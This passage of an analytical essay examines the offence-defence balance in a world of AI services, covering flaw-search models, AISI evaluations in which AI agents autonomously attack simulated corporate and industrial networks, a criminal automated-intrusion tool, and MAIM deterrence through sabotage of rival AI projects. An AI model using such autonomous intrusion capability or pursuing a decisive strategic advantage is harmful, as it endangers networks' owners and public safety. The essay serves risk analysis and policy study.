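*H* also varies between defenders. A company outside the programmes has no head start, and if its adversaries get an unrestricted open model before it gets a useful defensive one, *H* is negative and the exposed time is longer than the repair time. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. Wider access would help them, but each new member adds an account that an adversary might steal or obtain by deception.

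Software is also the easiest case, because defenders can copy a finished repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. Drexler's plan needs physical defences too, which somebody has to manufacture. If manufacturing them took two years from the day defenders got the necessary services, a seven-month head start would leave defenders exposed for 17 months.

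## Whether defence beats attack when both sides have the same services

Defenders lose their head start when adversaries get equally good services. After that, security depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this balance, often treated as a fixed feature of a weapon or a period, also changes with how much both sides invest. If two equally matched rivals both double their investment, the advantage may still shift from attack to defence or the other way. This matters for AI services because they let both sides do far more for the same money.

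### A program with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search it separately, and each finds a share *x* of them. The defender repairs everything it finds. A flaw is then useful to the attacker only if the attacker found it and the defender missed it. The chance of the first is *x* and the chance of the second is 1 − *x*. If the searches are independent, the attacker ends up with an average of

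100*x*(1 − *x*)

usable flaws.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10% of them, the attacker has 9 it can use because the defender missed them. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. When each side finds few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. Once each side finds more than half, further searching by both helps the defender, because few flaws remain for it to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

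The formula also covers unequal efforts. If the attacker finds *A* of *N* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker has *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws on average. For example, if there are 100 flaws and the attacker finds 50 while the defender finds 90, the attacker has an average of 5 usable flaws.

Even an average of one usable flaw is dangerous if the attacker needs only one. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has about a 63% chance of having at least one usable flaw. That chance drops to about 10% when both find 99.9%. The defender of an important system therefore has to find a share of the flaws well above the turning point.

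The model assumes that the two searches are independent, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't remove the basic pattern. Dropping the independence assumption helps the defender, since two sides with the same AI model tend to find the same flaws. If the correlation between their searches is *c*, the average number of usable flaws falls to 100*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *c*), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

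Attackers and defenders don't have to use the same model, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried several models on its own systems and found that they had different strengths. GPT-6 Cyber likewise found flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed. An attacker who searches with a model the defender hasn't tried might therefore find flaws the defender missed.

### Slow repairs and new code

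The calculation overstates how well defenders do, because it treats every flaw they find as repaired. If the defender can repair only a share *r* of those flaws before the attacker strikes, the attacker has 100*x*(1 − *rx*) usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender repairs all it finds | Defender repairs 90% | Defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
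| 90% | 9.0 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 10.8 | 50.0 |

In the last column, better searching never starts to favour the defender. The turning point is at *x* = 1/(2*r*), which is never passed if the defender repairs half or less of what it finds. In that case, better tools for both sides only add to the attacker's stock.

By early November 2026, Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws showed fixes for at most 14% of the reports that maintainers had received by late May, which is well below that threshold. If an equally good model had been available to adversaries by then, the extra searching would have helped them more than it helped the maintainers.

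New code causes a different problem. Suppose updates to a program add 20 flaws a month, and both sides search so well that they find each one almost immediately. The average number of open flaws is then roughly the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time a repair takes. That is about 20 if repairs take 30 days, about 2 if they take three days, and less than 0.1 if they take three hours. Searching harder would not reduce these numbers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

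Defenders have an advantage that the model leaves out, because a software company can search new code before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait. If the company first removes 99% of the 20 new flaws, an equally good attacker will find only 0.2 usable ones on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. Finding flaws that fast is a realistic goal for a browser that updates itself, but it doesn't help a hospital that depends on an old machine whose maker has stopped issuing updates.

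### Borders, missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe set out four conditions that together are sufficient for attack to benefit first and defence later as investment grows. A defender who fully covers one point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. With less investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. And the attacker must need to succeed at individual points to succeed overall.

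A land border can meet all four. In a simple example, two equal armies face each other at a border with ten crossings. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at a crossing, and can fit at most one unit there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads out evenly. If each army has one unit, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With three units each, a total of 1.2 get through. With five units each, nobody gets through, because half a unit defends every crossing. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Maginot Line as a historical parallel. France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany's plan exploited the gap.

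Missile defence is an exception to the pattern. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two of 10 missiles get through, or 200 of 1,000, so the damage grows with the number of missiles. A ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors to stop them all, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that enlarging both sides' missile forces probably favours attack, however large the forces get.

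Drexler's plan for overwhelming defences would raise the ratio of interceptors to missiles, which has a very different effect from increasing both. If a hundred interceptors were fired at each missile and each had only a 5% chance of hitting, about 0.6% of the missiles would get through, provided the interceptors didn't all fail for the same reason. But an equal rival could build more missiles, so the plan needs either interceptors that are far cheaper than missiles or an agreement to limit missiles.

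Drones may be easier to defend against than missiles. Defending drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that larger swarms would eventually benefit defence.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies might favour attack at every level of investment. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one so far by luck. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal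 and a battery.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't police closely enough to prevent nearly all highly illegal acts by individuals or small groups. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

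Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type and Bostrom's example | What happens | Why people do it |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A very small minority wants to |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | Fear of a rival, or gain |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Many people each do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Ordinary motives such as money and convenience |
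| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A new technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | They wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the costs |

The wars that critics of the services model fear are type 2a, and Critch's story of companies that slowly crowd out human needs resembles type 2b. Type 1 is the hardest case for the idea that defenders with equal services can keep up with attackers.

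Bostrom uses two cases to show when a type 1 technology would defeat ordinary policing. In the first, five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky nuclear device of modest power. Most cities would probably survive, though a rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous. In the second, the same team could, with the same effort, make a disease that kills billions after a single release. Only one group in the world would have to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

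Police usually rely on deterrence, and governments restrict dangerous materials. Deterrence fails against people who don't care what happens to them. Restrictions fail if the materials are already everywhere or too many industries need them, and secrecy fails because others can rediscover the same idea. If there is also no good protection against the weapon itself, the authorities have to stop every attempt before it happens. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people today. Very few of them could carry out such an attack now, but Nielsen fears that AI will remove this protection.

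Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, and he treats it as about equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range covers about four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers lowers the death toll by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it would change the outcome in roughly 7 or 8% of cases.

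Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. Another reason for optimism is that death rates from conflict show no obvious long-run trend, even though weapons have changed enormously. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the offence-defence balance. A peaceful century might mean that attack is difficult, or that it is so easy that everyone is afraid to start a war. The record also doesn't cover technologies that haven't been invented yet.

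Drexler and Bostrom disagree less about whether defence against an engineered pandemic is possible than about how much intrusion it would take. Drexler's claim that well-placed AI resources "can thwart anything" appears to contradict Bostrom, but the defence he proposes is to monitor gene synthesis everywhere and step in early. A world that did this would already have left Bostrom's default condition.

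### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, wants to improve protection without giving a central authority so much power. He set out the idea in a late 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, and calls it d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) says researchers and funders should speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help to harm them, and prefer technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it in a small elite.

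Buterin's examples include open-source vaccines, which many laboratories could make without waiting for one company, and cleaner indoor air, which reduces the spread of any airborne disease, including one nobody has identified. He also cites Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds context to misleading posts if users who often disagree with each other rate a note as helpful, and cryptographic proofs, which can let people show they are entitled to a service without revealing who they are. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) adds physical resilience to the list.

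Some of these examples lack the symmetry in the flaw calculation. A program that finds flaws helps whoever runs it, whereas an air filter is almost useless to an attacker. More spending on filters therefore helps only the defenders, even if the attackers are just as rich.

Buterin also has a political reason to favour defence. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he contrasts island sea powers, which were able to value freedom and trade, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered. Jervis's comparison of Britain with Austria supports part of this, since Britain's position gave it time to wait. The comparison is weaker evidence about freedom at home. Britain's navy also helped it to conquer other countries as well as protecting the British.

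Bostrom's differential technological development, which Drexler's plan also draws on, is a similar policy. Bostrom suggests, for example, speeding up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and slowing work on technologies that make weapons easier to build. But he thinks this mainly delays the danger. If protection against some weapon is much harder to develop than the weapon, changing the order of research won't close the gap. Buterin's approach works best if such weapons don't exist, or if general measures such as clean air reduce their harm enough.

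The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* criticises defensive acceleration from a political science perspective. It argues that technologies have no fixed offence-defence balance, that defensive ones such as anti-missile systems can be very destabilising, and that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention. This is a serious objection to defences that states build against each other, for the reasons Jervis gave. It has little force against air filters or vaccines, and the essay accepts that some defensive acceleration in biotechnology is very promising if people do it carefully and on a large enough scale.

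### AI attacks on simulated networks

AISI has the most careful public tests of how well AI agents attack computer networks. One of its simulations, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The models start with access to the network, which contains weaknesses for them to find.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10.

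Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 would still appear in about 37% of such comparisons. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. No model had finished it before, and the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 runs.

An attacker with a larger budget can also get further with the same model by using more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over eighteen months and found that each tenfold increase in computing power brought a similar gain in performance, with no sign of levelling off.

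We can learn little from these results about the balance between attack and defence, because the simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

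AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate weaknesses. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

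The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but still had no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than intended. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that a model could avoid a capable security team. But AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and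 Haigh pointed out that many real networks may be less secure than this one.

The test is more encouraging when attacker and defender have the same model, because the defender could run that model against its own network first, for a similar price, and close the routes it finds. How much that helps again depends on how quickly the organisation can make the repairs.

Real attacks show that many organisations are not quick enough. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a tool that criminals and others have used since at least August 2026 to automate much of an intrusion. Some attacks gained high-level access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of a backup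 service. The tool lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once. The attackers mostly used inexpensive Chinese models, so they evidently didn't need the best services available. But the FBI doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so we can't tell from these cases how often defence works.

### AI-assisted repair

The best controlled evidence on repair comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, finished in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used software, and the teams' AI systems had to find and repair them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43 of those, or about 80%. That rate is well above the level at which giving both sides better search starts to help the defender. But these flaws were planted, and in the real world somebody still has to accept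 each repair and install it on every machine.

UK government teams tested leading models on their own defence work in 2026. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that the teams got the best results by giving each model a narrow task within a larger process and having a human expert check anything important. This kept false alarms under control. Many models scanned code about equally well if the process around them was good. AISI's own experiment also suggests this, since every model it tried found something worth fixing.

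This way of working is close to Drexler's services, with bounded tasks, several components and a person in charge. The attackers in AISI's simulations were agents given only an objective. Defence may suit bounded services better than attack does, because defenders know their own systems and can divide the work in advance, but nobody has tested this directly.

Defenders don't always need the newest model. A bank with last year's model and a good process for making repairs may protect itself better than one with the latest model and a six-month repair backlog.

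### Biology

The calculation about software flaws depends on repairs that a defender can copy to every machine. No such repair exists for human bodies, so we can learn little about engineered diseases from the evidence on software. The balance there depends on how much AI helps somebody make a disease, and how well people could detect it, vaccinate against it and keep it out of the air.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of the first question in February 2026. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

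Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, which is too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. A standard 95% confidence interval for AI users' chance of success runs from about a fifth to almost three times that of the other group. The tasks also covered only part of what a real attack would take.

The trial is good evidence that AI didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. However, it used models from mid-2025 and doesn't show how AI affects trained biologists, who might benefit in different ways. Such results can also go out of date quickly. In AISI's cyber security tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it on every attempt. Laboratory work may change more slowly because it takes practice with real materials, but no comparable trial has yet used a 2026 model.

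Early detection matters because diseases spread exponentially. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days earlier has 1/64 as many cases. Laboratories can test sewage for known diseases, and some cities detected COVID-19 this way before diagnosed cases rose. Broad genetic sequencing can also detect unfamiliar diseases, but it costs more, and someone has to decide whether an unusual result is a threat.

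Vaccines are slower. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. The UK authorised the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. AI could hardly have saved much time on Moderna's design. Nearly all the delay came from testing and manufacturing. Better services might speed these up, but people would still have to wait to see whether a vaccine is safe and works.

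The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. An unchecked outbreak that doubles every five days grows about a millionfold in that time, so even the faster timetable relies on other measures to slow its spread until a vaccine is ready.

Air cleaning can do some of that even when the disease is unknown. In a room where the air mixes well, tripling the rate at which filters or ventilation remove particles cuts their concentration to a third. Certain ultraviolet lamps can do more. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested them in a room-sized chamber and reduced airborne bacteria by about 98%. There is much less evidence on how many infections such lamps prevent in ordinary buildings. People also catch diseases at close range, at home and outdoors.

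Defence against disease doesn't need one perfect technology, because several partial measures can together stop an outbreak. To use invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air prevents half of those infections, the number falls to 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing. If masks and early vaccines also prevent 40% of the rest, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

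### Why the answer differs by field

Defence has its best prospects in software. A program has a limited number of flaws, its maker can search for them before anyone else, and one repair can protect every user. If both sides' services keep improving, companies that control their code and send out updates quickly will probably end up ahead of attackers.

Networks are harder to defend than single programs because they also include old machines, badly chosen settings and people who make mistakes. If both sides have the same services, attackers probably have the advantage at present against organisations that take weeks to repair a flaw. Provably secure software could eventually change this for the parts of a network it covers. Tests with an active defence team would show much more about which side has the advantage than existing tests do.

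Biology only partly meets the conditions for a defensive advantage. A good vaccine protects one person fairly well, but covering everyone means producing and delivering billions of doses, and some people will refuse them. Clean air would have to reach homes, schools and buses in every country. Both are possible in principle, but cheaper design work would not be enough to make either of them cheap. For now, the main protection against a deliberate pandemic is that making a dangerous disease is difficult and hardly anyone wants to do it.

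The damage from a single failure differs too. Most attacks on software do limited damage, and a company that loses its data can often restore it from a backup, so a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would be excellent. The same success rate would not be enough against a disease like the one Bostrom imagines, because about one attempt in a hundred would get through.

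## Whether rivals stay evenly matched

Rivals with equally capable AI services may still fight, and they may not stay evenly matched. The early critic who imagined every planning service predicting victory for whoever struck first also thought that one secret discovery could break the balance.

### A secret advance in hardware

In the critic's example, the United States finds a much more efficient way to build the hardware that runs neural networks, which makes systems closer to the scale of the human brain feasible. The government classifies the discovery and keeps the research that follows to itself. Once that research reaches the superintelligent level, the United States can use its AI services against others with little fear of retaliation. Spies might steal the software, but China would have no hardware that could run it. The critic accepts that trying to dominate the world would still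 be risky, but thinks China couldn't stop a government that was willing to take the risk.

The example is meant to challenge Drexler's expectation that nobody will try to take over the world while others are just as advanced and could punish the attempt.

Such a discovery would be hard to keep secret. New chips need factories, specialised suppliers and thousands of engineers, and satellites can photograph a large data centre. A better algorithm is easier to hide, but a rival could also steal it more easily and run it on existing machines. An advantage that is both hidden and hard to copy is therefore less likely than the example suggests.

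One rival could also pull ahead openly. The United States openly restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless they qualify for an exemption for companies with American headquarters. President Trump said that week that he wanted China to get only older chips, but noted that China makes its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). An open advantage gives the weaker side time to catch up, but also time to consider a preventive war of the kind Powell describes.

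### Drexler on centralisation

Drexler concedes much of the critic's point. He expects automated research to favour organisations with private tools and large resources. He writes that if progress then accelerated steeply, wide gaps could open between competing groups, and the strongest capabilities would in effect belong to the leader. In discussing superpowers, he allows that such a gap could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

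He doesn't say how likely this is. His model allows for many developers or one dominant one, and he sees some advantage in each. A single leader would be easier to control from the centre. Several organisations with complementary capabilities would depend on each other, and each could learn more about what the others were doing.

Rival states already depend on each other to some extent. China supplies minerals that American industry uses. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Because each side can hurt the other without using force, both have a reason for restraint. They also have a reason to become self-sufficient, and the restraint will weaken if they succeed.

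Centralisation is a serious problem for Drexler's defensive plan, which relies on the world's existing services being far stronger than any newcomer. If one principal controls most of those services, nobody else has enough of them to hold that principal back.

### Two rivals three months apart

How much a head start matters depends on how capability grows. Suppose we can measure capability with a single number, and two rivals follow the same path, one three months behind the other.

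If capability doubles every 12 months, a leader who stays three months ahead is always 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower, so the relative gap doesn't widen.

Now suppose that better services also speed up research, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to capability. If the leader starts at 1, its capability after *t* months could be

24/(24 − *t*)

and the follower's would be 24/(27 − *t*). The leader's first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes six and the third takes three.

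| Months elapsed | Leader's advantage with steady growth | Leader's capability with accelerating growth | Follower's capability with accelerating growth | Leader's advantage with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 times | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 1.19 times | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 times |
| 18 | 1.19 times | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
| 21 | 1.19 times | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 1.19 times | 16 | 5.3 | 3 times |
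| 23.25 | 1.19 times | 32 | 6.4 | 5 times |

The follower is three months behind throughout. The lag hardly matters for the first year, but by the last row it puts the follower at a fivefold disadvantage.

The formula reaches infinity at 24 months, which no real process can do. If the leader's capability instead stops growing at 32, the follower reaches that level three months later and the two are equal again. Before then, the leader spends about four and a half months at least twice as capable as the follower. Security depends on whether the leader can do something lasting in that time, such as crippling the follower's research.

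The follower may also shorten the delay by hiring the leader's staff, studying its products or stealing its work. It can do less about a shortage of chips.

### Leads between developers and between states

Leads between AI companies have been short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and other companies took about a year to match it. More recently, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and an OpenAI model did the same about a month later. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders could test, so they would leave out a much better system that a company or government kept secret.

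Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. A steady delay in months doesn't establish that the balance is stable, because it is compatible with both kinds of growth in the table. With a seven-month delay, steady growth would leave the leader about 1.5 times as capable. Under accelerating growth, the leader would be 3.3 times as capable at month 21 and more than 10 times as capable at month 23.25.

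The United States and China are less evenly matched in computing power than in model quality. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance of the AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's dataset, and China had 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, so the true shares may differ.

A five-to-one advantage in chips doesn't make a model five times as good. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of more than 95% between AI performance and the logarithm of computing power, and on that scale a fivefold advantage is only a little over two doublings. Chips also determine how many copies of a model can run at once. If two states have the same hacking service, the one that can run five times as many copies is stronger. The critic's stolen software would therefore be less useful to China, which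 could run fewer copies of it.

The table's accelerating columns depend on how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. If a 10% improvement speeds up research enough to bring a further 5%, which then brings 2.5%, and so on, the process fades out after a total gain of about 20%. For the feedback to sustain itself, each round must bring at least as much as the one before. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback isn't yet that strong. A sudden runaway lead is therefore less likely for now, but the feedback could strengthen as AI takes over more of the research.

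### When a lead becomes decisive

Even a large lead in AI may not let one state dominate another that has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others in most conflicts, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed an enemy's infrastructure, but couldn't stop nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also stop nuclear retaliation, since its AI might locate every submarine and mobile launcher or provide an effective missile defence.

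A follower with a fifth of the leader's capability could therefore still deter an all-out attack, as long as enough of its nuclear weapons could survive one. Meeting that condition is much easier than keeping up in AI. The weapons wouldn't protect the follower from smaller attacks, though, because threatening nuclear war over a hacked power grid isn't very credible.

Fear can cause a war long before anyone has a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States didn't go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

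### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make use of this fear. They argue that no great power will allow a rival to gain a monopoly through AI, because the rival could dictate to everyone else if it kept control of a superintelligent system, and could destroy everyone, including itself, if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage any attempt before it got that far, and a government that expects sabotage has little reason to try.

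They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. They think the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not the two governments have recognised it.

A state could respond to a threatening project by first spying on it and then secretly interfering with the system's training. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary and that protecting a large project would be extremely difficult. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could attack it during construction, and it could still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

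The comparison with nuclear weapons is helpful up to a point, because in both cases stability depends on each side staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an understanding, modelled on the 1972 limits on missile defences, that nobody will fortify AI data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan conflicts with Drexler's hope that AI will produce software nobody can hack. If a data centre ran on such software, rivals would have one less way to stop a dangerous project without bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want AI developers to protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Better security against criminals will usually make spying harder for governments too, although a government can devote far more people and money to breaking in.

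Nuclear deterrence also threatens a much worse punishment than sabotage does. Suppose, for example, that a government would gain 10 points from world dominance and lose one if sabotage destroyed its AI project. Trying for dominance is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than about a 91% chance of succeeding. If the punishment is instead nuclear destruction, and the government would lose 100 points, a chance of about 9% is enough to deter it. Saboteurs therefore have to be very reliable or threaten something beyond the project. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for threats against a rival's other assets, but such threats would make a wider war more likely if deterrence failed.

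Saboteurs may also have to attack repeatedly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent, a computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. Iran repaired the damage and continued to enrich uranium. Delaying an AI project by a few months might be enough to restore a balance, as in the three-month example, but only if the saboteur used the time to catch up.

### Whether anyone would see the project in time

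Sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, so somebody must recognise the project while it is still under way. Nuclear retaliation doesn't require such early detection, because it follows an unmistakable explosion.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites can easily find large data centres. But photographs show only the building and its power supply, not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Their proposal therefore relies on spies at first. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, since a government that lets inspectors in is less likely to have its ordinary AI services attacked by mistake. AI inspectors like those in Drexler's later essays might eventually carry out these inspections without revealing a project's secrets.

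This is a reasonable answer if progress is steady and needs enormous data centres, but a weaker one if research accelerates. In the table, the leader's advantage grows from double to fivefold in just over two months, which leaves little time to arrange an inspection, argue about the result and prepare a response. The critic's secret hardware would cause a different problem, because an outside estimate based on the building's size would be too low.

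Threatening a project can also lead its developers to hide it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons through a larger secret programme. Data centres are hard to hide today because they use so much electricity, but hiding them would become easier if better methods reduced the computing power developers needed.

In a world of AI services, rivals might have no single project to watch, because research would be spread across many separate tools. A state could gain a large lead from the combined effect of tools that each looked harmless, and a rival that wanted to stop it would have to attack much of that state's economy. MAIM is much better suited to a world in which a few giant projects lead the field.

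### Where the line would be

Deterrence also requires states to know what will provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If these copies made research just ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

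That distinction is clear at the extremes, but a laboratory may hand its work over to machines one task at a time. If people still choose the research questions but machines do everything else, it is unclear whether a recursion has begun. A government that wants to avoid being sabotaged could keep a few people involved and deny that one has, and a nervous rival could reasonably disagree.

Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds among the "wicked" problems of AI strategy, which have no final technical solution. They suggest that states tell each other in advance how they would respond at each stage, and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. This would help two governments that broadly agree about the danger. But they also say a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. The most fearful rival with the means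 to act would then set the effective limit, and the others might not know what it was.

They reject a voluntary pause partly because states couldn't verify that others had stopped, yet MAIM requires states to find out much the same thing. They answer that the threat of force gives states a reason to allow inspections they would otherwise refuse. A threat would plausibly help, but no government has yet agreed to such inspections.

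### Whether sabotage would lead to war

A state that discovers sabotage may retaliate, particularly if it thinks its rival is trying to get ahead. To limit the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could improve their means of cyber sabotage so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest clear warnings about each stage of escalation, which would make it less likely that anyone mistook limited sabotage for the start of a war.

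They also see an advantage in secret sabotage. Training an AI system often goes wrong for innocent reasons, so a government might not realise that anyone had interfered. This reduces the risk of retaliation, but it also weakens deterrence, because a government that blames bad luck has no reason to stop. Once both sides know that sabotage is likely, either may also make the opposite mistake and blame the other for an ordinary failure.

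Advance warnings deal with part of this problem, since a general threat can deter even if individual acts stay secret. But governments also need a way to reassure each other during a crisis, so that an accident doesn't lead to war.

### The American and Chinese talks

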